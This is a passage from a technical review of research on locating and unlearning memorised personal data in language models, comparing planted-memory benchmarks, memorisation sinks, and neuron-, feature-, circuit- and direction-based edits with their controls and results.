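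They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. When a text was about someone in group 3, the training procedure calculated adjustments for the whole network but kept only those to group 3's weights. Ordinary text could change any weight. The trained models correctly answered questions about many of the people and scored close to the original models on general benchmarks.

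The researchers next asked unlearning methods to erase data belonging to three of the groups and keep data belonging to the other three. They scored each edit by how well it distinguished the weights that held the data to be erased, about 15% of the eligible weights, from the rest. Their measure is the ROC AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}})$$

Here $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a random weight inside the mask, $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a random weight outside it, and ties count as half. The score can be how much the edit changed the weight. If an edit changed two weights inside the mask by 5 and 2, and two outside it by 3 and 1, the inside weight has the larger change in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An edit whose changes are unrelated to the mask gets about 0.5.

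Boglioni and colleagues also tried scores based on whether the edit reversed the change made during planting, and on comparisons with a model that had no planted data. They reported the best AUC for each method. For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were as follows:

| Method | Tokens of erased addresses still correct | Tokens of retained data still correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
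| AlphaEdit, which edits feed-forward matrices in layers 4 to 8 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose modules to edit | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO, which trains the model against the unwanted answers | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad, which knows the true mask | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses, but the weights it changed were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored. In the larger model, its AUC was 0.512, and it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for OracleGrad.

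OracleGrad's AUC is high by construction, because it can edit only weights inside the mask. The AUC presumably falls short of 1 because some of those weights hardly moved. OracleGrad's clean erasure is more interesting, because the method is very simple. It trains the model to do worse on the data to be erased and better on the data to be kept. But restricting an edit to any 15% of the weights might limit the damage elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues don't report the same edit on a random 15%, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing where the data is stored.

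They also tested whether the erased data could be recovered. They fine-tuned each edited model on other people's data and then prompted it 200 times about each erased person. Models edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant for the numerical fields. An imprecise edit therefore doesn't always leave the data easy to recover.

#### Why LACUNA does not score neuron detectors

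LACUNA measures which weights an unlearning edit changes, so an AUC of 0.515 doesn't show that nobody can find privacy neurons. SimNPO has no step for locating storage, and AlphaEdit's layers came from earlier research, not from a search of these models. Boglioni and colleagues didn't test DEPN, the masks of Chen and colleagues, or JEPA-PRUNE.

The random masks would also be useless for testing such methods. They consist of individual weights scattered through the network, so a neuron with 2,000 incoming weights will have about 100 in each group's mask, and no neuron belongs to a single group. Selecting whole modules doesn't help either, because each module contains roughly the same proportion of each mask. AlphaEdit and MemFlex could have scored well only by making the right distinctions inside the modules they edited, and Boglioni and colleagues found that they didn't.

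In LACUNA, data about people from different groups is stored in entirely separate weights, but those weights lie in the same neurons. Ablating a neuron therefore removes weights from all six groups at once. Tests on neurons could find no record specificity even in a model whose weights separate the groups completely.

Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole attention heads and whole feed-forward neurons, and the models memorised about as much as with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because this requires no assumptions about the architecture. A version of LACUNA with whole-neuron masks would let researchers score privacy-neuron methods on personal data with a known location.

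#### Records of the same type

In early experiments, some methods erased data poorly when the details to erase for some people were of the same type as the details to keep for others, such as email addresses. This was clearest with AlphaEdit, which suppressed both sets of records almost equally at stronger settings. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this to a large overlap between the activations for the two sets. They therefore made the erased and retained data in the final benchmark always differ in type, for example driver's licences to erase and email addresses to keep.

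That makes the benchmark an easier test of record specificity. Even so, AlphaEdit couldn't separate the two sets of records, which were in different weights by design. So when a method erases Tom Brandt's address along with Ruth Okafor's, the model may have stored the two addresses in different weights.

#### How small a mask can be

Boglioni and colleagues first gave each group 1% or 2% of the weights, but neither model memorised the personal data to a usable degree. Memorisation became reliable only at 5%, and even then models trained without a mask memorised more.

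This seems to conflict with INJ, where 0.1% of the output vectors could hold a sentence. But each INJ model had to learn only one sentence while its other weights stayed fixed, whereas each LACUNA mask had to hold the details of 200 people while ordinary text kept changing the same weights. It may be hard for so few scattered weights to redirect a network that is changing around them. Raw capacity is probably not the limit, since 1% of a billion weights is 10 million.

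The result therefore doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, who suppressed most PII by masking about 2% of neurons. Their method picks the most useful neurons, whereas LACUNA picks weights at random. Breaking recall can also require far fewer units than creating it.

### Separating memories while the model trains

Because memorised text is hard to find after training, an engineer might decide in advance where the model will store it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried the obvious design, which divided each feed-forward layer into memorising neurons and general neurons. Texts that were repeated many times in the training data, and so were likely to be memorised, could update only the memorising neurons, while all other texts could update only the general ones.

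This strict separation made the model predict unseen text worse than a normally trained model, even with all its neurons in place. It also kept the general neurons from learning useful information about language from the repeated texts.

Removing the memorising neurons then made the predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by co-adaptation. Because all the neurons are active whenever the model processes text, the general neurons adjust to the memorising ones. Suppose a memorised story is about a boat, and the memorising neurons make the word "boat" slightly too likely in every story. The general neurons learn to lower its probability. Deleting the memorising neurons leaves that correction in place, so "boat" becomes too unlikely.

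Co-adaptation could also occur in LACUNA, where training on ordinary text changes all the weights while the planted data is present, but not in INJ, where the rest of the model is frozen. Co-adaptation also makes ablation harder to use as a test, because a neuron that stores only one memorised text may still be needed for other texts that the model learned while that neuron was present.

#### What the sink design achieved

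In their own design, Ghosal and colleagues let every text train a shared set of neurons, which made up 70% of each feed-forward layer in their first experiments. The other 30% were memorisation sinks. Each text had an identifier that switched on the same 30% of the sinks every time the text appeared and switched off the rest. After training, they removed all the sinks.

The design relies on forgetting. When a model memorises one text and then trains on thousands of others, they partly overwrite the memory, and the model learns it again at the next repetition. General patterns survive because many texts reinforce them. A text's own sinks are switched off for most other texts, so what they learn is better protected, and the model has less need to memorise the text again in the shared neurons. Because each sink is often switched off, the shared neurons can't come to depend on it.

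On a set of simple children's stories, the model without its sinks predicted unseen stories about as well as a normally trained model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. The normally trained model had almost no loss on the repeated stories, which means it had memorised them. In the model without its sinks, the loss on these stories rose to about 66% of its level in a model that had never memorised them. In larger models (360 million and 1.7 billion parameters), removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones.

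A good deal of memorised text therefore remained in the shared neurons. Individual sinks are not specific to one record either. If each text switches on 30% of the sinks, each sink is active for about 30% of the texts, and only the combination of sinks identifies a particular text. A search for a single neuron that holds one record would fail even in this model, which was designed to keep its memories separate.

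The design depends on recognising repeated texts so that every copy gets the same identifier. It still worked when up to 10% of the repeated texts had inconsistent identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. Personal data would be harder to handle because Ruth Okafor's address, for example, might appear in a hundred different emails, each with its own identifier. The shared neurons would be trained on the address in all of these contexts and could learn it as though it were general knowledge. Identifiers for people instead of texts might prevent this, but Ghosal and colleagues tested only repeated texts. They also haven't tested the design against someone trying to extract the data.

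### Whether planted memories resemble natural ones

The main objection to INJ and LACUNA is that real training adjusts the whole network rather than confining a memory to randomly chosen weights, and what the network already does affects where it stores new information. Dentan and colleagues summarise earlier research in which certain phrases in a prompt trigger parts of a memorised passage, and the model's general command of language supplies the rest. A memory like that has no sharp boundary, so there would be no exact list of neurons for a method to recover.

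Ghosal and colleagues provide direct evidence that the results depend on the kind of text. They trained one model on 100 ordinary stories repeated 128 times, and another on stories followed by random tokens, also repeated. They then used Chang and colleagues' code to select neurons with Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, and ablated them. With both methods, ablation damaged the model more when the target was an ordinary story. Integrated gradients worked very well for removing the random tokens but poorly for removing the ordinary stories.

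They also offer a mathematical reason, for a two-layer network without any non-linear step. Let $W^*$ be the smallest weights that handle all the other text, and let $\Delta$ be the correction needed to memorise one more item. The network could store the correction in a separate direction of its own:

$$\|W_{\text{separate}}\|^2 = \|W^*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$$

Or it could spread it over the $k$ directions that it already uses and one new one. If $\sigma_i$ is the existing strength of each direction, then

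$$\|W_{\text{spread}}\|^2 \le \|W^*\|^2 + \frac{2\|\Delta\|}{k+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{k+1}$$

With $\|\Delta\| = 2$ and three existing directions of strength 0.1 each, separate storage adds 4 to the squared size of the weights, while spreading adds at most 1.3. Training in this simplified setting ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, so it never stores the memory separately. The argument assumes both solutions are available and the existing strengths are small. A transformer is far more complicated, but the example shows that a network may not store a memory separately even when it has room to.

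Personal data probably falls between the two kinds of text in the experiment. Methods might find the neurons for the digits in Ruth Okafor's address fairly well and do much worse on the rest. Neither benchmark separates its results this way.

Planting information in a known place may also change the model itself. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia. For part of the training, a share that increased from model to model, they let biology articles update only a few dedicated attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and sometimes switched those units off for other articles. The more of this training a model received, the more distinct its internal vectors for biology became. For the same amount of forgetting about biology, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much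 on other subjects under two unlearning methods, but only slightly less under a third.

A model with planted data may likewise be easier to edit cleanly than an ordinary one. The comparison isn't exact, because biology covers far more than one person's record. LACUNA also scatters its masks over weights in the same neurons, which might not separate the internal vectors at all, and Boglioni and colleagues don't measure whether it does. They found that a classifier could barely distinguish the masked weights from the others by their distribution, but that rules out only an obvious trace of the planting.

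In both benchmarks, the locations are chosen at random because any more natural choice would require a theory of where models store data, and the methods being tested assume different answers to that question. A random location, fixed before the model is trained on the data, favours none of them. Chang and colleagues also drew a new set of neurons for each sentence, and repeating the GPT-2 experiment with different draws barely changed the results.

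INJ ranked the methods in broadly the same order as DEL, the same paper's ablation benchmark for naturally memorised passages. This is the best evidence that INJ measures something relevant to natural memories, although it covers only five methods and there are exceptions. In Pythia-6.9B with 0.1% planted, picking the most active neurons beat integrated gradients on INJ, but integrated gradients erased more on natural passages in the same model.

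The comparison supports using INJ to decide which method to try first, but not applying the recall figures to natural data, where a recall of 50% would have no clear meaning if the memory has no boundary. Boglioni and colleagues accept that dense models may not store memories in very localised places, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to known weights from the start.

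To make planted storage more natural, a researcher could first fine-tune a copy of the model on the personal data with no restrictions and record which neurons change most. They could then plant the same data in only those neurons of a fresh copy. This would avoid the circular test because the neurons would be chosen by how much they changed in training, without using an attribution score. Methods that do well on random locations might do better or worse on these.

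## Whether features, circuits or directions are more specific than neurons

A model can keep two memories apart and still use the same neurons for both, as LACUNA's models did by design. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Ruth Okafor's address sets them to (3, 3), and a catalogue's part number sets them to (3, −3). Zeroing the first neuron damages both memories equally, leaving (0, 3) and (0, −3). But the two memories lie along different directions, so removing the direction (1, 1) instead reduces the address to (0, 0) and leaves the part number at (3, −3).

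When privacy neurons are also used for other text, the cause may be the choice of neurons as the unit of study rather than the way the model stores PII. Researchers have also tried features, circuits and directions, usually with different controls from those used on neurons.

### Features and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, used a version that takes the vector $a$ passing from one block to the next and computes

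$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\right), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training makes $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible. In Gemma2-2b, $a$ has 2,304 entries, while $z$ has 65,536, of which at most 512 are nonzero. Packing unrelated things into one unit is the supposed cause of polysemantic neurons, and having so many features makes this less necessary. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its entry in $z$ to zero and replaces $a$ with the resulting $\hat a$ in the model.

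#### What PrivacyScalpel found

Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b on the Enron emails and asked each model for 3,300 people's email addresses, using four prompts per person. Gemma2-2b gave the right address 5.15% of the time. They measured utility as average accuracy on three sets of questions about science and everyday knowledge.

They tried two kinds of edit. Ablation removed the features that were most active while the model read email addresses. Steering pushed the features away from a direction that separates text with email addresses from text without them. For their comparison with "neurons", they applied each edit directly to the entries of $a$. These entries are not the feed-forward neurons of earlier sections, and the experiments don't include DEPN or a learned mask.

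| Edit to Gemma2-2b | Features: leakage | Features: utility | Entries of $a$: leakage | Entries of $a$: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 | 5.15% | 58.77 |
| Ablate 100 units | 3.72% | 58.54 | 4.58% | 58.10 |
| Ablate 1,000 units | 0.03% | 58.25 | 2.83% | 58.07 |
| Ablate 2,000 units | 0.01% | 58.05 | 0.01% | 55.40 |
| Steer the most active units, using a classifier | 0.00% | 58.19 | 0.03% | 58.07 |
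| Steer by the difference between averages | 0.00% | 56.60 | 0.00% | 57.25 |

Features did clearly better under ablation, but the budgets are hard to compare, since 2,000 units are 3% of the features and 87% of the entries of $a$. The model still worked after losing so much of the vector, probably because the edit affected only the last token at each step. With the best steering method, features were ahead by only 0.12 points of utility and 0.03 points of leakage. With the difference between averages, the plain entries did better. In Llama2-7b, ablating 50 entries also left less leakage than ablating 50 features (1.27% compared with 1.70%).

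None of these results shows that the features are specific to memorised addresses. The questions used to measure utility don't involve email addresses, so a model could lose the ability to write them altogether without its score falling. Something like this may have happened. Frikha and colleagues developed the edits without using the test addresses, so features found from some people's addresses suppressed those of thousands of others. This is evidence against the features being specific to individual records. The researchers didn't test other kinds of PII or ablate random features.

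### Whether features separate concepts better

More general comparisons of features with neurons give mixed results. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently each unit behaves across $k$ concepts, such as four topics of news story. If $f_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activation on concept $i$, $M$ is the average of those distributions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread, the unit's score is

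$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

A score of 0 means the unit behaves identically on every concept, and 1 means its activations for different concepts never overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, the entries of the model's own vectors averaged between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets. Features averaged between 0.43 and 0.65 with a 16,000-feature autoencoder, and slightly more with a 65,000-feature one. Part of this gain may come from rarely active features, because a unit that is active on only one concept scores 1 even if it was active only a few times.

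Fereidouni and colleagues then suppressed one concept at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on that concept with the average loss on the others, much like the ablation table described earlier but with concepts in place of kinds of PII. Zeroing features was more selective than zeroing the model's own units in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, features did better in 38 of 40. Features therefore respond more selectively, but zeroing them, the usual method in work on privacy neurons, doesn't take advantage of this.

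*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate functions inside models, found that features were no better than ordinary hidden units at locating the variables a model uses in a task. A method that learned its units from labelled examples did best.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reached a more favourable conclusion about features that encode facts. Ablating the most active feature in Gemma-2 cut the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of ablating one neuron. Features linked to a group of facts also stayed mostly inactive on other facts, unlike neurons. Editing features erased more invented private facts, such as social security numbers, than neuron-based methods did, and caused less damage to general abilities.

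A larger effect per unit isn't evidence of specificity. The features with the strongest effects came from the vector after a feed-forward layer, which combines the outputs of every earlier layer, while a neuron contributes one term to one layer's output. Replacing $a$ with an imperfect reconstruction $\hat a$ can also damage the model's output even when no feature is ablated. In PrivacyScalpel, passing the activations of block 20 through an autoencoder was enough on its own to reduce leakage from 5.15% to 3.27%. At block 9, where the main experiments took place, it had no effect on leakage.

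### Testing features against random directions

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the random-direction control that PrivacyScalpel lacks. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. In three layers of each model, they searched for the feature that most reduced the probability of each kind of PII, which gave 36 cases. They then pushed the activations against the feature's direction and, separately, along random directions by the same amount and at the same tokens.

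Seventeen of the 36 features seemed to work when judged only by the fall in the log-probability of the PII. The full test also required the correct tokens to drop in the model's ranking, and both effects to be at least five times those of a random direction. Only one feature passed, for names in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. If the required ratio had been two instead of five, only two more would have passed.

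In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, random directions suppressed all four kinds of PII more than the chosen feature did. A random direction may push a model into a state it never normally reaches, so Lee and colleagues also tried the directions of 20 other features from the same autoencoder. For names, all 20 had a larger effect than the chosen feature. None of the 20 had an effect close to that of the feature that passed in Llama. The Llama feature changed accuracy on three question sets by no more than one point, while two of the failed edits lowered it by 12 to 34 points.

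The feature that passed is good evidence that some features matter far more for PII than random directions do. It is not specific to any one person's record, because the researchers chose it using some people's names and tested it on other people's. The comparison with random directions also doesn't show whether the feature matters more for names than for phone numbers.

In three of the nine layers, the search chose the same feature for all four kinds of PII. One such feature, in layer 8 of Llama, was about equally active on all four kinds but lowered the log-probability of names 2.3 times as much as that of the other three. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the feature isn't a general marker of PII. But names may be easier to disrupt, and only a comparison with other features on the same four kinds of PII could rule this out.

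They also chose candidates by how often a feature was active just before the PII. Of 150 such features, 146 looked no different from a random direction when removed. However, this test can miss moderate effects. It compares how much of the model's preference for the true PII remains after removing the feature with how much remains after removing a random direction, and counts any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as no difference. Removing a feature could therefore reduce the preference by 40% and still count as no different from removing a random direction that had no effect.

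These failures don't directly refute PrivacyScalpel, which edited many features at once and used a different autoencoder. But they do show that, without a random control, a fall in leakage is weak evidence that features are specific to personal data, just as it is for neurons.

#### False discoveries and missing information

Searching a large set of features also produces matches by chance. If none of PrivacyScalpel's 65,536 features had anything to do with email addresses, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would still flag about 655 of them.

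Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled for false discoveries among the features of a small Pythia model run on film reviews. The method gives each feature an artificial decoy, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to whether a review is positive. A feature counts as a discovery only if its link to the label is stronger than its decoy's by enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Of the 512 most active features, 129 qualified. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise, but a feature can also fail because its effect is too weak to detect. The method tests only association with the label, so an ablation test would be needed to show that the model depends on the 129.

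An autoencoder can also miss the memory entirely. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* splits activations into the part that an autoencoder reconstructs and the part it omits, then uses each to detect whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. The omitted part gave better detection in all ten combinations of model and autoencoder. This is a serious problem for finding features specific to one record, because an autoencoder with 65,536 features can't give every person's address its own feature, and training favours reconstructing common patterns. It may well represent "an email address comes next" but omit the digits 4471.

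### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads or feed-forward layers, that together carry out a task. Each connection carries the output of one component to the input of another. Cutting a connection is more selective than removing a component. If one head supplies information to two later layers, a researcher can cut its connection to one and keep its connection to the other.

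To find the circuits that PATCH edits, Hughes and colleagues copied passages from the court records and replaced a name, location or "race" with another, such as "Berlin" with "New York". They estimated how much each connection contributed to predicting the original value, using the difference between the two versions and the slope of the model's output. This method doesn't isolate memorisation, because a connection that carries any city's name will also differ between "Berlin" and "New York".

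Each circuit reportedly recovered more than 75% of the model's original performance on its task. It therefore contains most of what is needed for that task, but it may also contain much that is needed for every other task.

Connections overlapped much less between categories than heads did, but the lowest overlap was still 23%. Two random selections of 5% of a model's connections would have a Jaccard index of only about 2.6%, so the circuits are much more alike than they would be by chance.

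#### What cutting the connections did

PATCH cuts only the high-scoring connections common to all three circuits, so it can't test whether connections are specific to one category. That would require cutting the connections found only for names and measuring the effect on locations.

To measure leakage, Hughes and colleagues generated 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt. In GPT2-Large, PATCH reduced the share of training PII that appeared in these texts from about 11% to 1.8%, while perplexity on unseen court records stayed within one point of the original 9.14. The 2024 neuron-editing method of Wu, Dong and colleagues reduced the share only to 7.1%. Part of this difference may arise because PATCH edits the model more heavily. In GPT2-Medium, PATCH raised perplexity by about one point and the neuron method by only 0.04, so editing more neurons might have narrowed the gap.

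PATCH was also tested on models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. In GPT2-Small, this training alone raised perplexity from 10.3 to 18.3, and PATCH raised it to 19.5. The share of training PII that leaked fell from 2.0% to below 0.5%.

The most interesting evidence about specificity is precision, the share of the PII in a model's output that comes from its training data. If an edit only made a model write fewer names, precision would stay about the same. Across the ordinary fine-tuned models, PATCH cut precision by 40% to 90%, so the connections seem to matter more for memorised PII than for PII in general, although damaged text full of garbled names would also lower precision. In GPT2-Large with differential privacy, precision instead rose to about 80% while the share of training PII that leaked fell to about 1%,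 which suggests that the edit suppressed other names even more than memorised ones.

The only control for ordinary text was perplexity on other court records, which share the style and stock phrases of the training text. Hughes and colleagues didn't cut random connections or look for a circuit behind non-private text, so it is unclear how much another cut of the same size would have reduced leakage.

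### Directions

A direction is a fixed combination of the entries of an activation vector, so neurons and features are special cases of directions. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) links the output of each kind of PII to a single direction in activation space. That direction also seems to work for PII from outside the training data, so it doesn't appear to be specific to individual values.

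A researcher can choose any direction, so it is easy to find one that looks specific. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, some direction nearly always separates 50 records perfectly from 50 others, even if the researcher divided them at random. The direction therefore has to work on records that were not used to find it.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, applied such controls to memorised public texts, including software licences. They trained a classifier to distinguish several memorised passages from close paraphrases, then tested it on a passage left out of its training. They trained a second classifier to distinguish two paraphrases, neither of them memorised, and subtracted its accuracy from the first classifier's. The difference averaged 0.323 across layers in Pythia-70M and 0.188 in a copy with random weights, so more than half of the apparent sign of memorisation didn't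 depend on the model's training.

They then removed the direction $w$, a vector of length 1, from the activations in the layer where the difference was largest:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

The difference in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text, and the average probability of each correct token fell by at most about 11%. So a direction can distinguish memorised from unmemorised text even if the model doesn't need it to recite the memorised text, just as a neuron can respond to PII without being needed to produce it. If a classifier finds a PII direction, it still has to be tested whether the model needs that direction to produce PII.

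### A stricter test or a different one

| Study and unit | Control on ordinary text | Control on other kinds of PII | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaaban and Elmahallawy: neurons | Perplexity on unseen text | Ablated name neurons and tested three other categories in one model | Same number in each layer |
| Frikha and colleagues: features | Three question sets | None | None |
| Lee and colleagues: features | Three question sets, for selected features | Compared effects on four kinds where one feature served them all | Random directions and other features |
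| Hughes and colleagues: connections | Perplexity on unseen court records | Compared circuits, but cut only their common connections | None |

PrivacyScalpel and PATCH passed different tests from the neuron studies, and in some respects easier ones. Both reduced leakage with modest side effects, but neither compared its edit with a random one. The one feature that passed Lee and colleagues' test has stronger support, because it outperformed both random directions and other features from the same autoencoder. This is a stricter test of whether the feature matters for PII, but not of whether it matters only for PII.

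The most direct test of category specificity is still the one on neurons, though it covered only one model and did not include the reverse test. None of these studies shows that editing a feature, circuit or direction can remove one person's data and leave a colleague's data of the same kind intact. A fair comparison would edit each type of unit in the same model until Ruth Okafor's address leaked equally rarely, then measure the effect on Tom Brandt's address, Okafor's phone number and ordinary emails. Until someone runs that comparison, the choice of unit is a plausible but unestablished explanation for why privacy neurons look shared.
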